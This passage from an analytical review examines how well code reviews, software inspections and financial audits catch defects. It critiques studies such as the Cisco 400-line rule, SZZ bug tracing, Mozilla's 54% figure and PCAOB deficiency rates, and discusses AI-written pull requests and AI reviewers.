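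McCann uses the formula to work out how slowly a team should read. In the example, there are 40 defects per thousand lines, each hour of preparation goes with four hours of inspection work in total, and a defect that reaches testing costs 16 hours more to fix than one found in the inspection. Leaving out costs that do not depend on speed, the hours of work per thousand lines are

4,000 ÷ R + 0.48 × R

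The first term is the time spent inspecting, and the second is the time added by defects that the inspection misses. Their sum is lowest at 91 lines per hour, where each is about 44 hours. At 300 lines per hour, the inspection takes only 13 hours, but the missed defects add 144 hours. The best speed depends on how much time each missed defect adds. If that were 4 hours instead of 16, the best speed would double to about 183 lines per hour.

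Other inspection records contain the number of defects found but not the number missed. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Meetings were limited to two hours, so covering more pages generally meant going faster. Inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page. But only 34 of the 203 dealt with code. Defects per page also varied by document type and were highest in software requirements, so differences between the documents could explain some of the apparent effect of length.

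NASA recommended a range for how many pages to inspect per hour, based on data from the early 1990s. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) checked whether the recommendation still held. Before 1995, inspections that followed it found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for other inspections. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

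A year earlier, the same researchers had reported that the recommendation still worked on the newer projects. That result disappeared when they discovered that some NASA centres had recorded meeting length multiplied by the number of attendees. Only 23 of the newer inspections followed the recommendation, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. In the old and new data combined, inspections that followed it found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work, as one would expect if careful reading brings diminishing returns.

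In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (1999), Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. Reviewers' preparation time predicted the number of defects found much better than the size of the material did. For the 101 code reviews, size had no significant effect once preparation time was accounted for. Reviewers spent somewhat more time preparing for larger pieces of code, but the increase levelled off, so they must have gone through the largest pieces faster. The typical code review covered 1,450 lines and took about eight hours of work in total. With three reviewers, the most common number, each person covered more than 500 lines per hour, counting meeting time.

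Larger pieces of code did not produce more findings. Reviewers may have found a smaller share of the defects in them, or the larger pieces may have contained fewer defects per line. The Nuremberg records are not enough to separate these explanations. They do suggest that managers should not assume reviewers will spend twice as long on twice as much code.

### The Cisco study and the 400-line rule

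Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and read fewer than 500 lines per hour. These limits come from a study at the networking company Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool that Cisco used, analysed the data and summarised the results in an article on the website CM Crossroads.

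Smart Bear used the number of defects found per thousand lines as its measure of a review's effectiveness. The number fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, and was lower when reviewers read faster. The article's explanation is that people given too much code stop reading carefully. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if large changes contained fewer defects per line.

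There is some evidence that they do. McCann plotted the number of revisions per statement against the size of program units in two Java projects. In both, it fell roughly in proportion to the square root of size, so a unit four times as large had about half as many revisions per statement. If defects in code changes follow the same pattern, and new code has 50 defects per thousand lines in a 100-line change, reviewers who always find exactly half of the defects would produce these results:

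| Lines in the change | Defects present | Defects found | Found per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 400 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 10 | 6.3 |

Smart Bear's measure falls by three-quarters even though the detection rate stays at 50%. Revisions differ from defects, so the true decline could be smaller or larger. Either way, the Cisco data cannot show how much of the pattern comes from inattention.

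The result for speed has another problem, because the number of lines appears in both quantities. Reading speed is lines divided by hours, and Smart Bear's measure is defects divided by lines. If a change renames a function across 2,000 lines, a reviewer can check it quickly and it will contain few defects. A few such changes are enough to make fast reviews look ineffective. Laitenberger and colleagues give a similar warning about research at another company, which also had size on both sides of the equation.

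Smart Bear did not interpret its measure consistently either. In about 15% of the reviews, the programmer had added explanatory comments for the reviewers beforehand, and these reviews found almost no defects. By the reasoning Smart Bear applied to large changes, these reviews were ineffective. Smart Bear considered this possibility but concluded that the programmers had found their own mistakes while writing the comments. It based this on a sample of 300 such reviews, where reviewers often disputed the comments or thought about other parts of the code. This shows that the reviewers were paying attention, but not how many defects they missed.

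The article also advises against reviewing for more than an hour at a time. The limit comes from dividing 400 lines by 400 lines per hour. The article adds that other research has found that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes.

The advice may still be good, but the specific limits have little support. Kemerer and Paulk, who measured the share of defects found, got results that agree with the advice on speed. The reviews at Cisco covered 1,280 lines on average, so the company did not follow the 400-line rule during the study, and nobody assigned changes to be large or small. Splitting a 1,600-line change into four parts will probably raise the number of defects reported per thousand lines only if reviewers then spend more time on each part or read it more attentively.

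### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. If reviewers start at the top of a large change and get tired, they should miss more defects near the bottom. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 developers reviewed changes with one defect in the first file and another in the last. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that developers spent significantly less time on the last file and were 64% less likely to find the defect in it.

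The size of the effect is unclear because the article says both that defects in the last file were 64% less likely to be found and that defects in the first file were 64% more likely to be found. If developers found half of the defects in the first file, they found 18% of those in the last file according to the first statement and about 30% according to the second. If the 64% is a reduction in odds, like the ratios in the security experiments, they found 26%. All three would be substantial drops caused only by the file's position in the list.

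Project records show a much smaller difference. *Does Order Matter?* covers 330,343 pull requests from 182 public projects. It assumes that a review missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, reviews missed bugs in 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

These percentages do not measure the share of defects that reviewers missed, because the bug may have been in the file long before the change under review, and the analysis includes only files that someone changed again. Comparing positions is also imperfect, since only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. In an earlier study that Rahman and colleagues cite, the comments in 44.6% of pull requests did not follow alphabetical order, so a file's position in the list is only a rough guide to when someone read it. These limitations could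 hide a larger effect, and the experiment is better evidence that order can matter.

In the project records, each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%. For example, if a file in a five-file change has a 30% chance of receiving a comment, a file in a 15-file change has about a 15% chance. Some of those files may need no comment because they only contain a new name for something defined elsewhere, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers have limited time for each pull request.

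In these data, more than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files later needed a bug fix, compared with 35% in those with ten files and 59% in those with more than 20. The authors suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. The measure is too crude to establish this, but the result is a reason not to assume that splitting work into ever smaller pieces will keep improving detection.

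Many developers share the concern about order. Of the 1,355 whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 63.9% were worried that it made them miss bugs or unsure whether it did. A survey can't show whether they actually miss more bugs, especially since reviewers are often wrong about how many defects they have found.

### More code for each reviewer

AI agents can now write complete pull requests, so the amount of code to review can grow much faster than the number of people reviewing it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of people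 reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

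Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number without any written human comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests per month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. For some of these approvals, the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

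He and colleagues did not measure detection rates, but the drop in coverage alone could reduce the share of defects that people find. Suppose human reviewers find half of the defects in the changes they review. If 89% of changes get a human review, people find about 45% of all defects, and if only 68% do, they find 34%. This assumes that unreviewed changes contain as many defects as the rest. The 34% estimate would be too low if the company selected safe changes for automatic approval, and too high if reviewers also read faster. A reviewer who used to read 200 lines per hour would have to read about 700 to get through twice as many pull requests, each 1.7 times as long, in the same time. By Paulk's estimates, that would lower the detection rate by another 7 to 14 percentage points.

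The company's own quality indicators show no such decline. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change also fell a little. Neither rate counts missed defects. A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than fix the defect. The merge rate is even less informative when reviewers approve more changes without comment, because missing a defect then makes a change more likely to be merged.

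At the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects that nobody had had time to fix, or new ones in AI-written code that reviewers had missed. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower or less visible damage remains possible.

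Public projects have moved in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. Developers in these projects seem to have become less willing to merge AI-written code unread, whereas the company was trying to increase its output.

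However, a review does not always provide a second opinion. In 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The developer did not write the code and knows best what it was supposed to do, but is also responsible for any ambiguity in the request.

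An approval from a second account may not mean that a second person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at a financial technology start-up where Manji was the technical lead. In the last two weeks, all 263 changes merged into the main version of the product, excluding automatic updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 cases (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which.

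One of two engineers approved each of the other 192 changes, and one of the two also used AI agents to read the code and draft the review. This engineer checked the agents' findings, decided whether to approve, and reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line." The same practice would distort studies such as the one by He and colleagues, which identify automated reviewers by their account names and behaviour, because an agent working through a person's account could easily be counted as a human reviewer.

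The start-up's workload helps explain the practice. On a typical reviewing day, an engineer approved six or seven pull requests. One that Manji selected as close to typical had 922 changed lines, and reading six and a half changes of that size at 200 lines per hour would take 30 hours. Some approvals were for routine updates, and a reviewer can safely skim some kinds of code, but nobody could have kept to the recommended speed at that volume.

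### Whether AI reviewers can replace people

Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners who conclude that human review is no longer necessary and that AI reviewers, or the agents that write the code, can do the checking. The company records partly support this view. If people approve most changes without comment and can't read slowly enough to find much, requiring their approval causes delay and may add little. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merge.

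At Manji's start-up, an engineer ran a new test five times on a local machine and saw it fail three times. It had passed the automated check, in the engineer's words, "green by luck", and the developers fixed it before merging. The same engineer noticed that two other AI-written changes could produce a wrong figure that looked valid, and approved both on the condition that someone fix the problem. The system recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

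Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the changed lines alone added little. These are two people's recollections. Software could also have done some of this work. For instance, an automated check could run every new test five times, if someone thought to set it up. The examples show that people still catch things that a particular set of automated checks misses, but not how often, or whether a better set would have caught them too.

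As a rough comparison, the best AI model in the benchmark from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed.

These two rates make it possible to estimate what an organisation would lose by removing its human reviewers. If people find a share h of all bugs, the model alone finds 0.796h + 0.642(1 − h), and people and the model together find h + 0.642(1 − h). The difference is 0.204h:

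| Share people find | AI model alone | People and AI model together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 20% | 67% | 71% |

Removing human reviewers lowers the share of bugs caught by about ten percentage points if they find half of the bugs, and by four if they are so rushed that they find only a fifth. The case for ending human review is therefore strongest where the review has already become superficial, but an organisation could also catch more bugs there by giving its reviewers less to read.

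The calculation assumes that people review just as carefully when they know an AI tool has checked the code, which may not be true. It also ignores false alarms. Developers rejected more than half of the functional comments from the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, as noted earlier, so someone has to decide which of its reports to act on. The benchmark also contains only bugs that somebody eventually recognised. If people and AI models tend to overlook the same kinds of bugs, the true detection rates, both separate and combined, are lower than these figures.

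## Project histories that show which defects review finds and misses

Most software projects record every change to their code, and many also keep the reviews and later bug reports. Researchers combine these records to look for defects that reviewers missed. Several well-known claims about code review come from this work, including the one mentioned earlier that 54% of reviews at Mozilla missed bugs, but none of these claims is a detection rate.

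### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

The usual method is an algorithm called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find the changes that fixed a bug, usually by matching descriptions of changes with reports in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that a fix removed or altered, look up the last earlier change to that line. That change becomes a suspect.
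3. Drop suspects that date from after the bug report, since they normally can't have caused the bug.

If a reviewer approved one of the remaining suspects, researchers count that review as having missed a bug.

The first step goes wrong when people file requests for improvements as bugs. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Herbold and others in which half of the "bug fixes" that SZZ identified were not bug fixes, while SZZ missed about a fifth of the real ones. The second step goes wrong when the last person to touch a line only changed its indentation, or when the fix only adds lines, which leaves nothing to trace. The unchecked negative number in the experiment by Braz and colleagues could be a bug of this kind, since a programmer can fix it just by adding a check.

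Researchers need bugs with known origins to test SZZ. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) uses fixes in which the developers had named the change that caused the bug. Lyu and colleagues ran six versions of SZZ on a much larger set of 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes from the Linux kernel, whose developers have routinely named the cause in their fixes since 2013. Only 40% to 60% of the changes that SZZ flagged had caused the bug, and it found 40% to 60% of the true causes.

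More than 17% of the Linux fixes removed no lines. In over 13% of cases, the fix and the change that caused the bug had no file in common. In one of these, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to update one of them. A reviewer looking only at the changed files would also have had trouble noticing the omission.

With error rates like these, SZZ can get the number of bad changes about right while flagging the wrong ones. This makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose 50 of 500 reviewed changes and 100 of 500 unreviewed changes introduce bugs. If SZZ flags half of these bad changes and an equal number of harmless ones, with the harmless ones split evenly between the two groups, the measured rates will be 12.5% and 17.5% instead of 10% and 20%.

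### What the 54% at Mozilla counts

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied 27,270 changes that Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, accepted in 2013. Some changes had more than one approving review, so there were 28,127 reviews in total. The researchers applied the original version of SZZ to bug fixes from that year and the following six months, and linked 15,188 of the reviews (54%) to a later bug. The share was nearly the same in each of the three largest parts of the project.

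The 54% figure is a share of reviews, not of bugs, and it leaves out every bug that reviewers caught, so it is weak evidence of the detection rate. If defects are scattered randomly over changes, 54% of approved changes will contain at least one when an average of 0.78 defects per change remain after review. That average would remain if changes started with an average of 0.78 defects and reviewers found none, if they started with 1.55 and reviewers found half, or if they started with 7.8 and reviewers found 90%. The last starting number seems too high for Mozilla, where the median change had 34 lines, but the first two are plausible.

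Also, some of the 54% probably had no bugs. Mozilla's tracker, Bugzilla, holds requests for new features and documentation as well as bug reports. Kononenko and colleagues couldn't tell these apart, so they treated every change with a Bugzilla number as a bug fix. If a developer adds a menu in March and another developer rewords it in June because of a new request, the March review counts as having missed a bug.

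The researchers checked SZZ's results for 100 changes by hand and found that 9% of the suspects were false, but they looked only for changes to formatting, comments and blank lines. The study also missed some bugs, because SZZ can't trace fixes that only add lines and some bugs surfaced after the study ended. Still, the 54% is probably closer to the share of approved changes that someone later revised for any recorded reason than to the share with bugs.

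Earlier studies estimated the share of bug-causing changes at 42% and 30% for Mozilla and 11% for Eclipse, another open-source project. The periods and methods differed, so these numbers don't show that Mozilla's reviewers got worse.

In the Mozilla data, reviewers with more pending requests were more likely to approve a change that the SZZ algorithm later linked to a bug, and reviewers who had completed more reviews were less likely to. Both effects were small. The model's coefficients imply a difference of about 4 percentage points between a reviewer with ten pending requests and one with none, and about 6 points between a reviewer with 1,000 past reviews and one with ten.

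Making a change ten times as long added over 20 points. Longer changes usually contain more defects and have more lines for a later fix to touch, so this increase doesn't mean that reviewers were less thorough with them. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation, so most of what separates the two groups of reviews remains unknown.

### Whether reviewed components have fewer defects

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared whole components (directories of code) instead of tracing individual lines. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release, and tested whether the count was lower when reviewers had examined a larger share of the component's earlier changes. Their data came from two releases of Qt, an application framework, and one release each of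 the graphics toolkits VTK and ITK. Their statistical models controlled for other factors associated with defects, such as a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

Review coverage was significantly associated with defects in two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicts no defects after release for a typical component with high coverage, one when coverage falls below 60%, and two when it falls below 6%. McIntosh and colleagues also examined participation in reviews, using only components with full coverage, and found that self-approval had the largest association with defects. The model predicts five additional defects in a Qt 5.0.0 component when authors approved at least 84% of its changes themselves.

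These predictions are less precise than they look because the researchers rounded every positive number up to a whole number, so "one defect" may mean a tenth of a defect.

The article's counts also allow a simpler comparison, without any adjustment for other factors. The table gives the share of components with at least one defect after release:

| Release | All changes reviewed | Some changes not reviewed |
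|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the defective components had full review coverage, but so did 90% of all components, so the 87% doesn't show that review is useless. Qt 5.1.0 was the only release in which fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects, but it was also one of the two in which coverage had no significant association with defects once the model included other factors, such as size and the number of occasional contributors. In ITK, fully reviewed components had more defects, possibly because developers had worked on them more.

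Unreviewed code also tends to differ from reviewed code in other ways. Nine of the Qt components with many defects belonged to the QtSerialPort subsystem, where reviewers had seen at most 10% of the changes. Developers had built many of its basic features in an experimental area with lax review rules. New, experimental code would probably have had more defects than average even with careful review.

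Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. Many of the measures are closely correlated, so analysts have to leave some out, and the apparent effect of review changed a lot depending on which were omitted. Models without review measures fit the data as well as those with them, or better. McIntosh, who discussed the results with the team, thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

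Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a model that tries to separate direct from indirect relationships, and found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, undiscussed changes tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and such files go on to have more defects anyway.

This is good evidence against the claim that skipping reviews adds two or five defects to a component, but it doesn't show that review finds few defects. Chrome requires a review for every change, so its records contain no unreviewed code for comparison. Projects may also review their riskiest code most carefully, which would hide the benefit of review. Suppose risky components start with 20 defects and careful review finds 70% of them, while safe components start with 8 and quick review finds 25%. Both end up with 6 defects, so an analyst would see no relationship between careful review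 and defects. The Lucent experiment avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random.

### What reviewers find and comment on

For *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. The company's reviewers reported 388 problems and the students 371. In both groups, over 70% of the findings concerned maintainability, such as unclear names, missing comments or code in the wrong place. About 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students' concerned how the program functions, and the rest were false alarms. These functional shares are close to the 18% of issues that led to functional changes in the Lucent results.

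Despite the low percentages, the reviews found a fair number of bugs. Twenty percent of 388 is about 78 functional defects, or eight to nine per meeting, even though the developers had already quickly tested the code. That testing also lowers the share of functional defects among the findings, because it removes them but leaves problems such as unclear names. In an older data set that Mäntylä and Lassenius used for comparison, the code had passed only minimal tests before review, and functional defects made up a larger share of the findings.

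Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, counted the changes authors made to their code during review, although a later article describes the results as a count of comments. They classified over 1,400 changes in two projects, and between 69% and 81% concerned maintainability. The difference matters because authors don't act on every comment and also make changes that nobody requested. In one project, 35% of reviewers' suggestions led to no change. In both, 10% to 22% of the changes were not made in response to a review comment, and in the project whose developers the researchers could interview, almost all of these were the author's own idea. A reviewer's questions may also prompt an author to reread the code and find a bug, which would not appear in a count of comments.

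Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 projects that claimed to review their code, and only these two consistently reviewed every change.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared what developers at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. In their survey, 44% of programmers said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, and 39% said it was to improve the code. But of 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements to the code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logical errors, such as a wrong condition, and only five were about security.

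The sample may understate the share of defects because Bacchelli and Bird chose only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer points out an obvious bug and the author fixes it without replying, the discussion has only one comment and is excluded.

The interviews suggest that reviewers report few deeper problems because changes are hard to understand. Many developers said understanding the change is the hardest part of reviewing, and one singled out "understanding the reason of the change." In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the task requiring the most understanding, well above improving code. A reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for can still suggest a better variable name. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed security problems.

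Of the programmers surveyed, 82% said that feedback from reviewers familiar with the files is different, mainly by being deeper and more detailed. This is the programmers' opinion, but it is consistent with the experiments, in which knowledge of the relevant kind of error predicted detection better than seniority did.

### The dispute over whether code review finds bugs

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft, report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of review comments indicate a possible defect, and at least 50% concern maintainability. The article is a short summary of a talk and doesn't give the number of comments or explain how they were classified, though the 15% is close to Bacchelli and Bird's 14%.

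The paper's argument is more moderate than its title. Czerwonka and colleagues write that reviews often don't find defects serious enough to block a change, and that they take a lot of time. Developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing, and the median change waits about 24 hours for all its approvals. Developers whose code was reviewed considered only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the third review. Czerwonka and colleagues want companies to use reviews more selectively.

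A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, correctly replies that the share of comments about defects has nothing to do with the share of defects found. Suppose reviewers write 400 comments on 100 changes, and 60 of them (15%) each point out a different real defect. The reviewers found 75% of the defects if the changes contained 80, but only 10% if they contained 600. If the team then installs an automatic code formatter and reviewers write 200 fewer style comments, the share of comments about defects doubles to 30%, although reviewers still find the same 60 defects.

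The post slightly overstates how many reviews would include a comment about a defect if each review had four comments. It says more than half, but if each comment independently has a 15% chance of being about a defect, the share is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%, and it would be lower if such comments tend to occur together. The post also cites a 2003 book for the claim that review finds 60% of defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius give the same percentage, citing a different publication. That percentage would be a detection rate, but neither the post nor their article explains how anyone counted the defects that reviewers missed.

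So the 15% doesn't support the Microsoft article's title, and the reply doesn't establish that review finds most bugs. The percentage does give some indication of how reviewers spend their effort. If a company reviews code only to catch bugs, and most comments are about names and structure, it may be paying for work it didn't intend to buy. But to decide whether the reviews are worthwhile, the company would need to know how many bugs they find per hour and what those bugs would have cost later.

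It is unclear whether the mix of findings has changed since these studies. The 75% figure for maintainability still appears in articles from 2025 and 2026, but the 2025 article took it from Beller and colleagues, so its figure doesn't describe current reviews. AI tools could change the mix in either direction. As noted earlier, about three-quarters of the comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit were functional, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study in which people reviewing with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. If AI tools take over remarks about naming and formatting, bugs will make up a larger share of human comments, even if people find no more bugs than before.

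## What auditors catch in real engagements

Audit files show that auditors correct many misstatements before a company publishes its accounts, but not how many they miss. The best estimate of what they miss uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. It suggests that no more than about a third of the frauds and other serious misstatements in published accounts normally come to light, and that outside auditors expose only a small share of those.

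### Errors recorded in audit files

When auditors find a misstatement, they note it in their working papers. The client then either corrects the accounts or, if the auditor agrees to waive the correction, leaves them unchanged. Eilifsen and Messier reviewed decades of research on these records in 2000. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) summarises the main results, which are that most detected misstatements are in a small number of accounts and that problems with accounting staff are a major cause.

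Caster and colleagues describe an analysis by Kinney and Martin (1994) that combined nine studies covering more than 1,500 audits over 14 years. On average, audit corrections lowered profits and assets by two to eight times the smallest amount that would count as material. A few very large corrections could account for much of that average, but the result is still good evidence that audits remove serious errors.

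Austen and colleagues collected newer data from the six largest audit firms in Norway. A partner at each firm chose audits of 1997 accounts that were meant to be typical, and the auditors filled in a questionnaire about each. Five of the 63 audits had no misstatements. The other 58 had 717, or about 12 each. Auditors found 537 of these, and clients themselves requested corrections for the other 180.

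Respondents to the questionnaire gave details of the five largest misstatements in each audit, 240 in all. Clients corrected about two-thirds of them, and auditors waived the rest. The average waived misstatement was about $137,000, below the average materiality threshold of $373,000. However, Caster and colleagues cite a simulation in which small errors together substantially changed some financial ratios, especially measures of profitability, even though their total was immaterial.

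The table shows how auditors first noticed the misstatements, compared with a study by Wright and Ashton that used data from 1984–85:

| Procedure | Norway, 1997 | Wright and Ashton, 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client's staff | 14% | 13% |
| Analytical procedures | 8% | 16% |
| Expectations from earlier audits | 7% | 22% |
| Tests of details, such as checking documents and reconciliations | 62% | 48% |
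| Confirmations and stock counts | 8% | not reported |
| Other | 1% | 2% |

Auditors found most of the Norwegian misstatements through tests of details, but this doesn't show that such tests are the most effective procedure. Auditors who spend most of their time checking documents will find most errors that way, even if asking questions would find more errors per hour.

The auditors blamed 23% of the misstatements on weak controls or review at the client, 21% on insufficient accounting knowledge, and 17% on other staff problems, such as inexperience or time pressure. Mechanical errors accounted for only 10%. Insufficient knowledge is the category closest to misunderstanding, so auditors evidently catch some errors of that kind.

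In a separate set of questions, auditors could give several causes for the same misstatement. The most common, cited in 47% of cases, was that the client lacked an appropriate control. In 23% of cases, auditors said accounting staff had too much work to do their jobs properly, about twice the share in a study of 1988 data. Incorrect manual calculations had fallen from 40% to 8%, probably because computers had taken over most of the arithmetic.

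The article compares computerised and manual parts of the business, but doesn't break the misstatements down by account. Its percentages imply that about 156 of the 218 classifiable misstatements affected a computerised area. Auditors blamed excessive workload for 26% of these and 15% of the others, a difference that was not quite significant. Missing controls were also a more common cause in computerised areas (53% against 37%). Austen and colleagues suggest that companies had installed new systems faster than the controls to go with them.

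These answers are explanations the auditors gave afterwards. Measuring how much overwork raises the error rate would require workload data from departments without misstatements.

### Why the files give no detection rate

The number of errors that reviewers find is only the numerator of a detection rate. The 537 misstatements that the Norwegian auditors found could be 90% of those that clients had not reported, or half. In five audits, the auditors found no misstatements, and the files don't show whether there were none or the auditors missed them.

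If auditors all use the same tests, any kind of error those tests can't reveal will be missing from every file, so comparing many files won't uncover it. Caster and colleagues report that auditors used a standard programme of tests in over two-thirds of the engagements in one set of studies, which may explain why they tested high-risk and low-risk clients so similarly.

The files are even less informative about fraud. Auditors rarely report it, and the studies that Caster and colleagues reviewed do not distinguish deliberate misstatements from mistakes.

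### What inspectors find in finished audits

Regulators provide a second look when they inspect finished audits. As described earlier, the PCAOB's deficiency rate for the Big Four fell to 8% in 2025. Ho and Flook give the results for each of the six largest American firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
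| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The 2025 percentages correspond to 39 deficient audits out of 312. In each, inspectors believed that the firm had issued its opinion without enough evidence. In one example from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), Deloitte audited a consumer-goods company but tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue. Its sample for testing revenue in one unit was also too small, so it had not done enough to know whether all the prices were correct.

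PCAOB reports have a separate category for incorrect opinions, which includes cases where an inspection leads the company to restate its accounts. Deloitte had none in 2025. According to the CAQ figure given earlier, only one of the 312 audits led to a restatement, so at least 38 of the 39 deficient audits did not. An auditor may also follow every rule and still miss a misstatement, for example by accepting a well-forged delivery note, and inspectors reading the same file will probably accept it too. The share of audits that miss a material misstatement could therefore be higher or lower than the deficiency rate.

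The way inspectors choose audits also affects the rate. Between 2023 and 2025, they found deficiencies in 21 of the 138 Deloitte audits they picked for risk (15%), and in 3 of the 45 they picked at random or for a special topic (7%). These numbers are small, but they suggest the published rates overstate how common deficiencies are across all of a firm's work.

Rates for other groups of auditors are much higher. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for all the firms it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Its inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

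IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) combines the results of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, all of whom inspect members of the same six global networks. The share of inspected audits with a significant deficiency fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* gives the 2025 count as 292 of 836 audits. IFIAR's survey covers inspection reports issued up to June 2025, so it excludes the latest American results.

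IFIAR warns that its figures do not measure changes in audit quality. But 35 of the regulators track whether their findings lead to a material misstatement, which is closer to the data needed for a detection rate.

The published number of deficiencies may differ from the number inspectors found. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report before the PCAOB's board. George Kramer, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17%, about twice the published 8%. He also notes that the dates of the four reports span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that the board removed some findings after the firms objected, but he has no direct evidence. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

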